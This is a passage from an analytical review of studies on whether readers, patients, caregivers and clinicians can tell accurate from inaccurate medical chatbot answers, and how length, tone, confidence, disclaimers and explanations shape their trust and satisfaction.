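Even if readers did respond to accuracy, the effect was too small to protect them. Suppose people read all 150 of GPT-3's answers, of which 44% were of low accuracy, and accepted 95% of the accurate ones and 87% of the others. The share of low-accuracy answers among those they accepted would be

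$$\frac{0.44 \times 0.87}{0.44 \times 0.87 + 0.56 \times 0.95} = 0.42$$

Readers' judgement would have reduced the share from 44% to 42%. The 42% figure is similar to an error rate among well-rated answers, but it is based on judgements of validity rather than satisfaction ratings, and it counts some debatable answers as errors.

### Whether style hid the errors

Shekar and colleagues measured how long the answers were, how positive their words were and how easy they were to read by a standard formula. None of these differed significantly between the groups. The accurate AI answers averaged 44 words, the inaccurate ones 40 and the doctors' 47.

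Readers therefore couldn't have used these features to pick out the bad answers. But this doesn't show that a pleasing style concealed the errors, since readers without the medical knowledge might miss an error however it was written. To show that style was responsible, researchers would have to write the same error in polished and in clumsy prose and find that readers caught it more often in the clumsy version.

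In one of the printed examples, a HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. Its answer is a single plain sentence with no warmth or detail to mask the error, but a reader would still have to know what causes the condition to recognize the mistake.

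The three measures are also crude. A readability formula doesn't measure whether an explanation is muddled, and readers understood the AI answers noticeably better than the doctors', so better writing may help explain why people preferred the AI to the doctors. It doesn't explain well why they accepted inaccurate AI answers nearly as often as accurate ones, since they found both about equally easy to understand.

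### Who readers think wrote the answer

In another of the three experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They did no better than chance, guessing correctly for 50% of doctors' answers, 53% of accurate AI answers and 50% of inaccurate ones. Yet they rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5, whether their guesses were right or wrong.

The stated source of the answers had a modest effect on trust. At the start of the label experiment, each participant saw one of three labels, which attributed every answer to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The table gives the average trust ratings.

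| Answer | Labelled "doctor" | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "doctor assisted by AI" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-accuracy AI | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |
| Doctors | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |

The "doctor" label raised trust in the accurate AI answers by nearly half a point. It did not significantly change trust in the inaccurate ones, and no label significantly changed satisfaction with any kind of answer. Shekar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's name adds trust only when the answer is also accurate. But they tested each kind of answer separately, and finding a significant effect for one kind and not for another doesn't show that the two effects differ. With only about 33 people per label, the test for the inaccurate answers could easily have missed a small effect.

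A doctor's involvement did not increase readers' trust when the label also mentioned AI. Readers trusted answers written by doctors least when they thought an AI had assisted. This matters for hospitals that plan to disclose that a model drafts their replies.

### The same answer with one fact changed

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared ratings of correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. They showed each of 5,151 US adults who already used chatbots one screenshot of a chatbot's answer, either correct or incorrect. The question was about houseplant care, an acceleration calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The correct medical answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and a maximum of 2,400 mg a day. The incorrect one gave 500 mg and 7,400 mg. The rest of the text was identical, including the advice to consult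 a professional, so any difference in the ratings would have to come from the numbers.

Across the three topics, people rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 out of 5 on average, and incorrect ones 3.63. With so many participants, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). The gap in trust was 0.08. The gaps in satisfaction and trust between Shekar's accurate and inaccurate AI answers were about 0.2. Both experiments suggest that lay readers have a slight ability to recognize a correct answer.

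On the next screen, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right and asked them to rate it again. The gap in trust rose from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations, and the gap in overall impression from 0.12 to 2.40. The researchers asked how likely people were to use or recommend the chatbot only after telling them whether it had been right, so any preference for using the chatbots that had answered correctly can't show that people recognized the correct answer. It does suggest that people care a great deal about accuracy when they know whether an answer is right.

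The experiment is also a better test of whether expressed confidence hides errors. Many of the screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence about whether experts agreed. The researchers assigned these signs without regard to whether the answer was right. People who saw one rated accuracy at an average of 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. They also gave correct answers an average of 3.77 and incorrect answers 3.62, so the signs affected their ratings about as much as correctness did.

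High confidence didn't make people worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Warren and colleagues found that people rated both kinds of answer higher when the chatbot seemed confident, but found no evidence that the gap between the ratings shrank. They also found no evidence that the gap depended on the topic, although people were more sceptical of the medical answers overall.

Icons showing that an answer had sources produced slightly more initial trust than confidence percentages did, but Warren and colleagues report that these indicators often scored no differently from no indicator. Participants saw a still image and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment didn't test whether checking them would have helped.

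### Errors that readers do notice

People can often spot bad medical advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to rate 15 short chatbot exchanges, ten with accurate advice and five with inaccurate advice. The exchanges covered common complaints such as chest pain, heartburn and a child's fever. On a 7-point scale, people trusted the inaccurate advice about 2 points less than the accurate advice. Depending on the exchange, 62% to 87% agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, while 11% to 36% agreed that the inaccurate advice was.

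The errors were probably easier to see because they conflicted with common knowledge. In the exchange that fooled the fewest people, the chatbot told a user to ignore their heartburn because it is never dangerous. Almost anyone might doubt that, whereas few people know the starting dose of labetalol. The exchange that fooled the most people contained a subtler error, in which the chatbot blamed a headache with disturbed vision on eye strain or dehydration.

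The design also made the task easier, because every participant could compare three exchanges about each complaint, two accurate and one inaccurate. A patient with one answer from one chatbot can't make that comparison. The accuracy labels are uncertain too, because Denecke and Gabarron assigned them without asking a clinician or checking the answers against guidelines.

The study used an AI tool to generate the exchanges, with instructions to make some answers sound confident and others tentative, and concluded that tone mattered little. But when participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded, the five inaccurate answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.3 out of 7, and the ten accurate ones between 4.8 and 5.8, whichever tone was used. Participants may have heard confidence in advice they already believed, in which case perceived confidence would not be a pure measure of style. The evidence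 is only suggestive, since the exchanges did not include every combination of tone and accuracy, and nobody checked beforehand that the two tones sounded different.

Raters with some knowledge may do better still. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, beginner, advanced and expert evaluators compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about drug treatment. Evaluators at all three levels preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases. Beginner evaluators found factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers and 6% of the physicians', while expert evaluators found them in 56% and 17%. Evaluators at different levels agreed poorly on which answers contained errors, so their shared preference doesn't mean that they had all seen the same mistakes. Knowledge doesn't ensure that raters notice every error, since clinicians also miss errors in drafts that a model has written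 for them.

### When real patients choose

Two newer studies recruited patients instead of online volunteers, and in both, the patients preferred the model's answers. Such studies are often less informative about accuracy than they first appear.

In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery from German patients. GPT-4o and two specialists answered them, and a third specialist graded the answers blind. Then 189 patients rated the answers without knowing the source. They preferred the model's answer 64.9% of the time and the specialist's 18.5%, and rated the two equally the rest of the time. On a 5-point scale, the model scored 4.5 for completeness and satisfaction, and the specialists scored 3.4.

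But the third specialist corrected 13 of the model's answers and 9 of the human ones before the patients read them. One of the model's original answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. The study therefore didn't test whether patients would notice such errors. It does show that patients can strongly prefer one set of answers even when an expert finds the two about equally accurate. The model's answers were more than twice as long, and patients tended to find the specialists' too short.

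In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues (2026) asked 328 patients in the United States, Switzerland and Lebanon to compare an uncorrected answer from ChatGPT-3.5 with one from an official website, again without naming the source. Each patient saw one of five questions. Patients were 0.70 points more satisfied with ChatGPT's answer on a 7-point scale and trusted it more. Like Shekar's participants, they couldn't reliably tell which answer came from an AI.

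The researchers did not assess accuracy, but they printed all the answers, and one of ChatGPT's differs from the guideline cited in the website's answer to the same question. The question was whether a woman must stop breastfeeding after a CT scan with iodine contrast, a dye that makes tissues easier to see. The website cited the American College of Radiology, which considers the dye safe for mother and baby. It added that a mother who is still worried may stop for 24 hours. According to ChatGPT's answer, the usual recommendation is to suspend breastfeeding for a short period. Patients rated ChatGPT's answer higher than the website's for both satisfaction (5.9 versus 4.7) and trust (5.3 versus 4.2).

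The patients could see the guideline and the name of the organization that wrote it, yet they still put more trust in the answer that contradicted it. Following ChatGPT's answer would do modest harm, since a mother might interrupt breastfeeding needlessly. Patients also preferred ChatGPT's answer, by 5.6 to 4.8, on how long to wait after an x-ray before trying for a baby. According to the website, no wait was necessary. ChatGPT advised consulting a professional and mentioned waiting periods of one to three months after significant radiation doses, which routine x-rays don't involve.

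These comparisons don't isolate the effect of an error, because the two answers also differed in length and manner. Most patients filled in paper forms that always showed ChatGPT's answer first for the breastfeeding question and the website's answer first for the pregnancy question. Order alone is therefore unlikely to explain both results.

On one of the five questions, patients were almost equally satisfied with both answers, at 5.6 for ChatGPT and 5.5 for the website. The person asking had listed several past scans and wanted to know whether the radiation was a lot. The website's expert went through the scans in detail and explained why the dose was low. This answer was the longest of the website's answers and the closest in manner to a chatbot's, so its length, detail or tone could explain why ChatGPT's advantage nearly disappeared.

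## Which qualities of an answer satisfy parents

Answers often differ in length, detail and tone all at once, so a reader's preference for one answer doesn't show which of these mattered. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, tried to separate them by asking caregivers to rate eight qualities of each answer and their overall satisfaction with it. Usefulness was most strongly linked to satisfaction, ahead of how correct the answer seemed. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct.

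### How the survey worked

The researchers recruited 191 people online, all primary caregivers of children under 18 in the United States. They compiled 40 questions about common childhood infections, such as flu and ear infections, and had clinicians at Children's Hospital Los Angeles review them. GPT-4o answered every question in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based (with references) and empathetic. Each caregiver rated two of the four answers to each of three questions, which produced 1,146 sets of ratings.

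Caregivers rated their satisfaction with each quality from 1 to 5. Usefulness meant whether the answer helped with the question, for instance by suggesting next steps or indicating urgency. Thoroughness meant depth, and comprehensiveness meant the breadth of topics covered. Accuracy meant how correct the answer seemed, and credibility meant how believable it seemed. The other three qualities were clarity, warmth, and readability and style.

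As in other satisfaction surveys, the scores clustered near the top of the scale. Every quality had a median score of 4, and the averages ranged from 3.77 for warmth to 4.26.

### How much each quality counted

Overall satisfaction was also scored from 1 to 5, and the step from 2 to 3 may not mean as much to people as the step from 4 to 5. The researchers therefore used ordinal regression, which relies only on the order of the scores. It estimates how the odds of a higher overall rating change when the rating for one quality rises by a point and the other seven stay the same. Their model also adjusted for generous and harsh raters and for differences between questions.

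The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio multiplies them. If a caregiver has a 50% chance of giving a higher rating, the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 2.53 raises them to 2.53, which is a chance of

$$\frac{2.53}{1+2.53} = 0.72$$

The same odds ratio raises an 80% chance to only 91%, because there is less room for an increase. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a 50% chance.

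| Quality | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | A 50% chance becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) | 72% |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) | 68% |
| Perceived accuracy | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) | 64% |
| Readability and style | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) | 64% |
| Credibility | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) | 60% |
| Warmth | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) | 60% |
| Clarity | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) | 59% |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) | 51% |

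Every quality except comprehensiveness had a statistically significant link to satisfaction. The exact ranking is less certain because many intervals overlap. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, even the gap between usefulness and perceived accuracy could be due to chance.

Usefulness was also likely to rank first whatever the answers were like, because satisfaction largely depends on whether an answer met the reader's needs, and the question about usefulness measures almost the same thing.

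The same person gave all nine ratings of an answer, so a good general impression could have raised them all together. The odds ratios therefore don't show that improving one quality would make caregivers more satisfied. The researchers don't report average satisfaction with each of the four styles, which would have been better evidence because they wrote those differences into the answers.

### What caregivers had said beforehand

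Before the caregivers saw any answers, they rated how important each quality was. They could give the same rating to no more than three qualities, so they couldn't call everything very important. More than 80% rated the importance of accuracy and credibility as high or very high, while nearly half rated that of warmth as low or very low.

In the regression, perceived accuracy was the third-strongest predictor of satisfaction and credibility the fifth, barely ahead of warmth. Huang and colleagues conclude that the qualities that best predict satisfaction are not the ones caregivers name as most important.

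The mismatch is smaller than it looks because an answer that seems correct usually seems believable too, so the regression splits the effect of one broad impression between two qualities. When a caregiver rated both a point higher, the odds of a higher overall rating were 2.75 times as great (1.81 × 1.52), slightly more than for usefulness alone. For readability and warmth together, the odds were 2.59 times as great. Caregivers apparently did care about correctness, as they said, but underestimated how much presentation affected them.

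### Too long and not detailed enough

The researchers also sorted the caregivers' written comments by theme. The most common praise, in 159 of 443 positive comments, was that an answer got straight to the point. The most common complaint, in 120 of 415 negative comments, was that an answer was too long, but almost as many (116) said it lacked detail.

Complaints that answers were too short and complaints that they were too long conflict less than they seem to. Caregivers who wanted more detail usually wanted something specific: a next step, a source or a reason for the advice. They wanted to know which symptoms to watch for and when to get help. One caregiver found an answer so short and unconvincing that it "seemed like the Temu answer to an Amazon question". Another, trying to read a long answer while caring for a sick child, felt "overwhelmed by too much fluff".

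This may be why comprehensiveness added nothing once the regression controlled for the other qualities. Covering more topics makes an answer longer but doesn't necessarily help anyone decide what to do. Several caregivers suggested a short first answer that they could follow up with questions. Thoroughness, a similar quality, may instead have accounted for the effect of comprehensiveness in the regression.

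The German patients who compared answers about weight-loss surgery complained instead that the specialists' answers were too short. People considering an operation may have more time to read than someone deciding what to do about a child's fever.

At least for advice on next steps, the answers that satisfy parents are also safer. An answer that doesn't say when to go to hospital is medically incomplete as well as unsatisfying. One caregiver pointed out that vague guidance could lead someone to wait when the child should already be in the emergency room.

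### The split over warmth

Caregivers disagreed about warmth more than about any other quality. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means ratings are spread evenly across the five possible scores. Agreement averaged 0.38 for warmth and 0.64 for perceived accuracy.

Caregivers praised a warm and natural tone in 118 comments, called an answer cold in 77, and called one too empathetic in 37. Eighteen participants, about 9% of the sample, rejected any display of empathy from an AI. Some called it fake or patronizing, some said it wasted time, and others trusted the medical content less because of it. One wanted to be able to believe the advice in an emergency, without the AI "sounding more like a friend at a kitchen table".

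The odds ratio of 1.48 suggests only that caregivers are more satisfied when an answer's tone suits them. It doesn't show that adding sympathetic phrases makes them more satisfied, because they rated their satisfaction with an answer's warmth, not the amount of warmth. Someone who prefers a clinical tone could give a plain answer 5 out of 5.

The caregivers knew that a chatbot had written the answers, so some of the objectors may have disliked the source more than the answers themselves. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a 2025 study with a large online sample, participants rated replies as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, whether or not one had. They gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies labelled as a physician's.

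### Disclaimers and trust

According to Huang and colleagues, disclaimers increased trust in higher-risk situations and reduced confidence in lower-risk ones. Caregivers often welcomed a line such as "I am not a doctor" next to a dose, a treatment or a serious symptom, but tended to find it redundant or patronizing next to basic facts. One wrote that blanket disclaimers "reduce confidence in the advice" because they make every answer seem equally uncertain.

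This finding rests on 23 favourable comments and 18 unfavourable ones. The researchers did not show caregivers the same answer with and without a disclaimer, so they could not measure the disclaimer's effect on trust. The pattern is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment.

It is also unclear whether disclaimers make people more careful. Denecke and Gabarron asked participants to judge 15 chatbot exchanges, seven of which included a disclaimer. For those seven, the share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50%, for accurate advice about a rash, to 89%, for advice to ignore heartburn. Without a disclaimer, the share still reached about 88% for inaccurate advice about chest pain. People may have been reacting mainly to the advice and the symptom, and the wording of the disclaimers varied, so the study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

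Chatbots now rarely say they are unqualified, but they nearly always recommend seeing a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with an explicit disclaimer, not counting advice to see a doctor, fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models, though the 2022 figure comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

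*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found that 97% of 908 answers from four models recommended seeing a professional. The models gave more urgent advice for more urgent complaints, but they also referred most people with minor complaints. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models on mental health questions, found a similar pattern. When a patient or caregiver asked, 95% of answers recommended a professional and 14% included a disclaimer.

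If the caregivers' comments are a good guide, many of these warnings are in the wrong places. Caregivers wanted disclaimers on dosage advice, but across all the models Sharma and colleagues tested, disclaimers were rarest in answers about drug safety and interactions, at 2.5%. Advice to see a doctor in nearly every answer also resembles the routine caution that caregivers disliked. Unpopular advice may still be correct, though, and Reis and colleagues did not assess the answers' accuracy.

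### Seeming correct and being correct

Huang and colleagues started with more than 20 qualities from earlier evaluation schemes and removed those that need medical expertise to judge, including agreement with current guidelines and potential harm. This was reasonable for a survey of lay readers, who struggle to tell a correct drug dose from a dangerous one. But the only measure of accuracy left was how accurate the answers seemed to parents, and the researchers don't report asking any expert to grade them.

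The study can't show whether the satisfying answers were correct, because caregivers would have given the same 1.81 for perceived accuracy to wrong answers if they were equally confident in them.

Response style may also have influenced how correct the answers seemed. In 47 comments, caregivers praised answers for citing sources, and in 49 they criticized a lack of credible sources. GPT-4o supplied the references in the evidence-based answers, and the researchers don't report checking that these references existed or supported the advice. Readers who didn't look them up would have been just as impressed by invented ones.

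Paediatricians could still grade the answers for accuracy, since there are only 160. Each already has ratings from about seven caregivers, so the grades would show what share of well-rated answers contain errors.

### Specialists also score longer answers higher

Expert raters can judge accuracy, but an answer's length can also affect their scores. Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, gave 60 invented messages from orthodontic patients to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three orthodontists scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which model wrote each one. The team collected answers in English and Turkish, but 48 of Gemini's 60 Turkish answers were cut off, so the main comparison uses only the English ones.

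Gemini had the highest average score, at 4.04, against 3.86 for GPT-4o and 3.85 for Claude. Its answers were also about twice as long, averaging 547 words against 288 for GPT-4o and 265 for Claude. Across both languages, length alone accounted for about 56% of the variation in total scores. The researchers estimated how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. The table shows Gemini's lead over Claude in points, with negative values where Claude was ahead.

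| Quality | Before adjusting for length | After adjusting for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 0.232 | −0.060 |
| Accuracy | 0.006 | 0.044 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.559 | −0.073 |
| Tailoring to the patient | 0.256 | −0.096 |
| Safety | 0.028 | −0.012 |
| Respect for the patient's decisions | 0.072 | −0.153 |
| Average of all six | 0.192 | −0.065 |

Gemini's overall lead disappeared after the adjustment. Claude was then slightly ahead on the average and on respect for the patient's decisions, and none of the other differences remained significant. GPT-4o and Claude did not differ significantly with or without the adjustment. In a second analysis of all three models, the adjusted averages were 3.94 for Claude, 3.93 for GPT-4o and 3.87 for Gemini, and the differences could have been due to chance.

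However, this second analysis compares the models at the average length of the English answers, about 367 words. Claude's longest English answer had 355 words and GPT-4o's had 357, so their adjusted scores are extrapolations. Giving all three models the same word limit would have been a more direct test.

Longer answers deserve some of the credit they receive, because they can contain more useful information. Adjusting statistically for length removes that credit along with the credit for padding. Length correlated most strongly with the score for comprehensiveness, at 0.84, the only quality with no separate link to satisfaction among Huang's caregivers. A chatbot tuned to please these specialists might therefore give answers that a worried parent finds too long.

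Accuracy correlated much more weakly with length, at 0.26, and the three models' average accuracy scores in English differed by only 0.06 points. Of the orthodontists' accuracy scores, 88% were a 4 or a 5, and the three orthodontists never all considered the same answer unsafe. With so few errors to find, the study could not test whether a longer or warmer answer would have made them more likely to miss one.

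## When patients prefer the treatment that guidelines reject

Correct medical advice can disappoint a patient who expected something else. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 200 adults in Bangalore, India, pairs of chatbot conversations with the same diagnosis but different treatments. Of the first 100, 54% preferred the chatbot that over-prescribed. The other 100 saw a version in which the guideline-aligned chatbot briefly explained why it was not recommending the expected drug, and 85% preferred that chatbot.

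### What the participants compared

The researchers recruited people on a large institutional campus in July 2024, where the staff range from engineers to drivers and kitchen workers. They worked with two local doctors to write conversations about a man's cold, a toddler's viral diarrhoea and a young woman's tension headaches. They chose these conditions because their treatment in India often departs from guidelines. One study they cite found that 61% of outpatients received an injection, although only 5–10% of cases needed one.

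Participants saw the conversations as WhatsApp screenshots. The table paraphrases what each chatbot told the man with the cold.

| | Over-prescribing chatbot | Guideline chatbot | Explaining chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | None | None | This treatment is preferable to antibiotics, which are for bacterial infections and not for colds |
| Medicine | An antibiotic once a day for five days | Paracetamol every 6–8 hours as needed, if the fever goes above 100°F | Same as the guideline chatbot |
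| Other advice | Steam inhalation, rest, fluids | Steam inhalation, rest, fluids | Steam inhalation, rest, fluids |

The man's temperature was below 100°F, so the guideline chatbot was in effect recommending no medicine for the time being.

For the toddler, every chatbot recommended oral rehydration solution, a drink that replaces lost water and salts. The guideline chatbot added zinc, while the over-prescribing one added a drug to stop the diarrhoea. The explaining chatbot noted that such drugs work quickly but are not recommended for children under two. For the headaches, the choice was between oral painkillers when the pain was severe and a paracetamol injection that day. The explanation was only that doctors reserve injections for acute cases.

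Each participant compared two chatbots on all three conditions and said which one's advice they would accept, and why. One group of 100 compared the over-prescribing chatbot with the guideline chatbot, and another 100 compared the over-prescribing chatbot with the explaining chatbot. The researchers counted a participant as preferring a chatbot if they chose it for at least two of the three conditions.

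### What the explanation changed

| Participants who | No explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred the guideline-aligned advice | 46% | 85% |
| Chose it all three times | 11% | 43% |
| Chose the over-prescribing chatbot all three times | 23% | 2% |

Raghunath and colleagues write in their abstract that a majority of users reject guideline-aligned advice. This overstates the result, because 54% of 100 people is not significantly more than half.

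Participants were about evenly split overall, but their preferences differed greatly by education. Of the 50 participants with a degree, 32 preferred the guideline chatbot, compared with 14 of the 50 whose schooling had ended by grade 12. Both results differ significantly from an even split.

Education still made a difference once the chatbot explained itself. The researchers don't break down the second group's preferences by education, but we can calculate a minimum for people without degrees. Of the group's 100 members, 85 preferred the explaining chatbot and 53 had degrees. Even if every graduate preferred it, so did at least 32 of the other 47, or 68%. The explanation therefore seems to have persuaded many of the people who had been least willing to accept the guideline advice.

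In this study, changing the wording removed most of the conflict between correct advice and what people wanted, without changing the recommended treatment.

### Why participants wanted the drug

Many participants thought a consultation should end in a treatment. One saw no point in taking time off work to be told to rest, saying, "We can take rest by ourselves." Some felt this more strongly about the toddler, because leaving a sick child without medicine seemed dangerous to them.

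Others trusted treatments that had seemed to work before. One participant's doctor always gave antibiotics for a fever, and another participant called an injection "a permanent solution". Such experience is misleading when an illness clears up by itself. *Recovery attributions and future expectations for antibiotics after precautionary prescribing* (2025) describes how a patient who recovers after an unnecessary antibiotic may credit the drug and so expect it next time.

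Participants also wanted the chatbot to talk like a doctor, which to them meant being brief and giving orders. One participant found it hard to take the guideline chatbot seriously because it offered more options than a typical Indian doctor would.

A few people called the over-prescribing chatbot smarter, more human or more empathetic. Raghunath and colleagues say that the chatbots differed only in the treatment, and they swapped the surrounding dialogue between chatbots across participants. If so, these people credited the chatbot with empathy because they liked its prescription. This is a problem for any study that treats empathy ratings as a measure of tone alone.

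However, the chatbots worded their treatments somewhat differently. The over-prescribing chatbot gave definite instructions, while the guideline chatbot used phrases such as "as needed" and offered zinc-rich food as an alternative to the supplement. One participant complained that the guideline chatbot opened by saying that medicines weren't needed. Some participants may have preferred the firmer instructions as well as the drug. The researchers could have tested this by making the guideline advice equally firm, with set hours of rest and a set amount to drink.

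Many participants also seem to have disbelieved the correct advice, not just disliked it. Only two of the first 100 said they preferred the guideline chatbot because antibiotics don't work against viruses. One person thought antibiotics would help even with a virus, by strengthening the immune system. The researchers asked whose advice people would accept, not whose was correct, so they can't say how common such beliefs were. But if people didn't know a fact, it makes sense that a sentence stating it changed their choice. That sentence might have less effect on someone who already knew the fact and wanted the antibiotic anyway.

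Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, had 1,502 US adults rate advice about cholesterol and chest pain. Participants found accurate but counterintuitive advice less credible than intuitive advice, especially about chest pain. Whether advice was intuitive affected its credibility about as much as whether it supposedly came from a nurse or an AI.

### How strong the evidence is

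Raghunath and colleagues used convenience samples from one workplace. The participants were about 70% men, had an average age of 30, and were judging imaginary patients. The researchers recruited the two groups separately and don't report assigning people to them at random. Still, the groups were similar in age, sex and education, and the difference between 46% and 85% is much too large to be due to chance.

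The side-by-side comparison is a bigger concern. The explanation was an argument against the drug the other chatbot had recommended, and the over-prescribing chatbot offered no argument in return. Participants may have preferred any reason to none. A patient who gets one answer from one chatbot would not see this contrast. A researcher was also present throughout and read the conversations aloud to people who were not comfortable reading, so some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers considered right.

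A British experiment avoids several of these problems. Theodoropoulou, Lisi and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, randomly assigned 769 adults to different versions of 16 imagined consultations about coughs and similar symptoms. In one version, the doctor only described the examination findings, while in another the doctor added that the cause was probably a virus and that antibiotics work only against bacteria. In unclear cases that did not need antibiotics, the share of people who thought they needed them was 42.7% with the findings alone and 8.9% with the added explanation. Participants judged each consultation separately, without seeing competing advice. Because the added text gave both the diagnosis and the reason antibiotics would not help, the reason alone may have had a smaller effect.

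Giving patients more reasons against a treatment may not help. In *Testing Different Message Styles about Unnecessary Antibiotics Using an Online Platform*, Stenlund, Appelt and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with about 1,070 people each. Participants imagined a doctor who advised against antibiotics for sinusitis because they don't shorten the symptoms. Some also read that antibiotics harm gut bacteria or contribute to drug resistance. The extra reason did not significantly change how likely people were to keep asking for antibiotics or how satisfied they were. Because every participant read the first reason, the experiments can't show how much it helped.

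People who accept advice in a study may not follow it. In a randomised trial of 1,297 parents, described in ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), talking to a chatbot raised parents' intention to have their children vaccinated against HPV. The effect was still present after 15 days, but the conversations did not increase reported vaccinations. According to Healio's *Waiting room intervention lowers patients' expectations about antibiotics* (2021), patients in New Zealand had lower expectations of receiving antibiotics after watching a short presentation before their appointment. Their doctors did not prescribe significantly fewer antibiotics, but these practices already prescribed so few that the trial was unlikely to detect a fall.

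### Whether an explanation could sell wrong advice

Raghunath and colleagues did not give the over-prescribing chatbot an explanation of its own. It could have added, for example, that an antibiotic keeps a cold from settling on the chest, which sounds sensible but is not a good reason to treat an ordinary cold with antibiotics. Such an explanation might have helped participants notice the bad advice, since one said that an explanation made it possible to work out whether a treatment was wrong. But it might also have made the chatbot seem educated, as another participant said an explanation did.

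In the British experiment, people followed the doctor's explanation whether it was for or against antibiotics. When the case was unclear but did need antibiotics, the explanation raised the share of people who thought they were needed from 84.8% to 96.9%. Theodoropoulou and colleagues used only correct explanations, but people who could not judge these cases from the symptoms would have had little basis for rejecting an incorrect one.

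Doctors can influence patients by recommending treatment they don't need. In *Impact of an Educational Leaflet About Asymptomatic Bacteriuria and Urinary Tract Infection* (2025), 504 US adults aged 65 or over imagined that they had bacteria in their urine but no symptoms, which did not require antibiotics in the case described. A leaflet explaining this made participants more comfortable going without antibiotics, while a surgeon's recommendation to take the drugs made them less comfortable doing so.

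Doctors may be vulnerable too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions, read a model's answer with its cited sources, and then answer again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, doctors who thought at least one source supported the model gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no such support.

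These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random. A doctor who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more likely to see a source as supporting it. But the pattern was similar for good advice. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 77% of the time when they saw support for it and 34% when they didn't.

Outside medicine, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI. Explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, this improved their decisions overall, but they became no better at spotting its mistakes.

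It therefore seems likely that a plausible sentence could also persuade users to accept wrong advice, though perhaps less easily when the error conflicts with something they know. A developer can reasonably use such sentences to make correct advice more acceptable, but users' acceptance of advice is no evidence that it is correct.

### Antibiotics and star ratings

Doctors faced this conflict long before medical chatbots existed. In a 2018 study that Healthcare Dive summarized, Martinez and colleagues examined 8,437 online consultations for respiratory infections. About 66% ended in an antibiotic prescription, although most such infections are viral. According to NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018), doctors' prescribing rates ranged from 19% to 90%, and those who prescribed more tended to get better ratings (correlation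 0.41).

Foster and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12,842 online consultations for children, as CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reported. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) covers 47,695 rated consultations at a company that trains its clinicians to explain why an antibiotic isn't needed. The table gives the share of consultations with the top rating.

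| Study | Antibiotic | Another drug | No drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martinez and colleagues | 91% | 86% | 72% |
| Foster and colleagues | 93.4% | 88.9% | 80.8% |
| Kambam and colleagues | 97.7% | 95.6% | 92.4% |

In each study, the gap between an antibiotic and no drug shrinks by more than half when the patient gets some other drug. This fits the view, common among the Bangalore participants, that a visit should end in a treatment. A nasal spray may be a harmless way to meet that expectation, but the other drugs in Foster's study included oral steroids.

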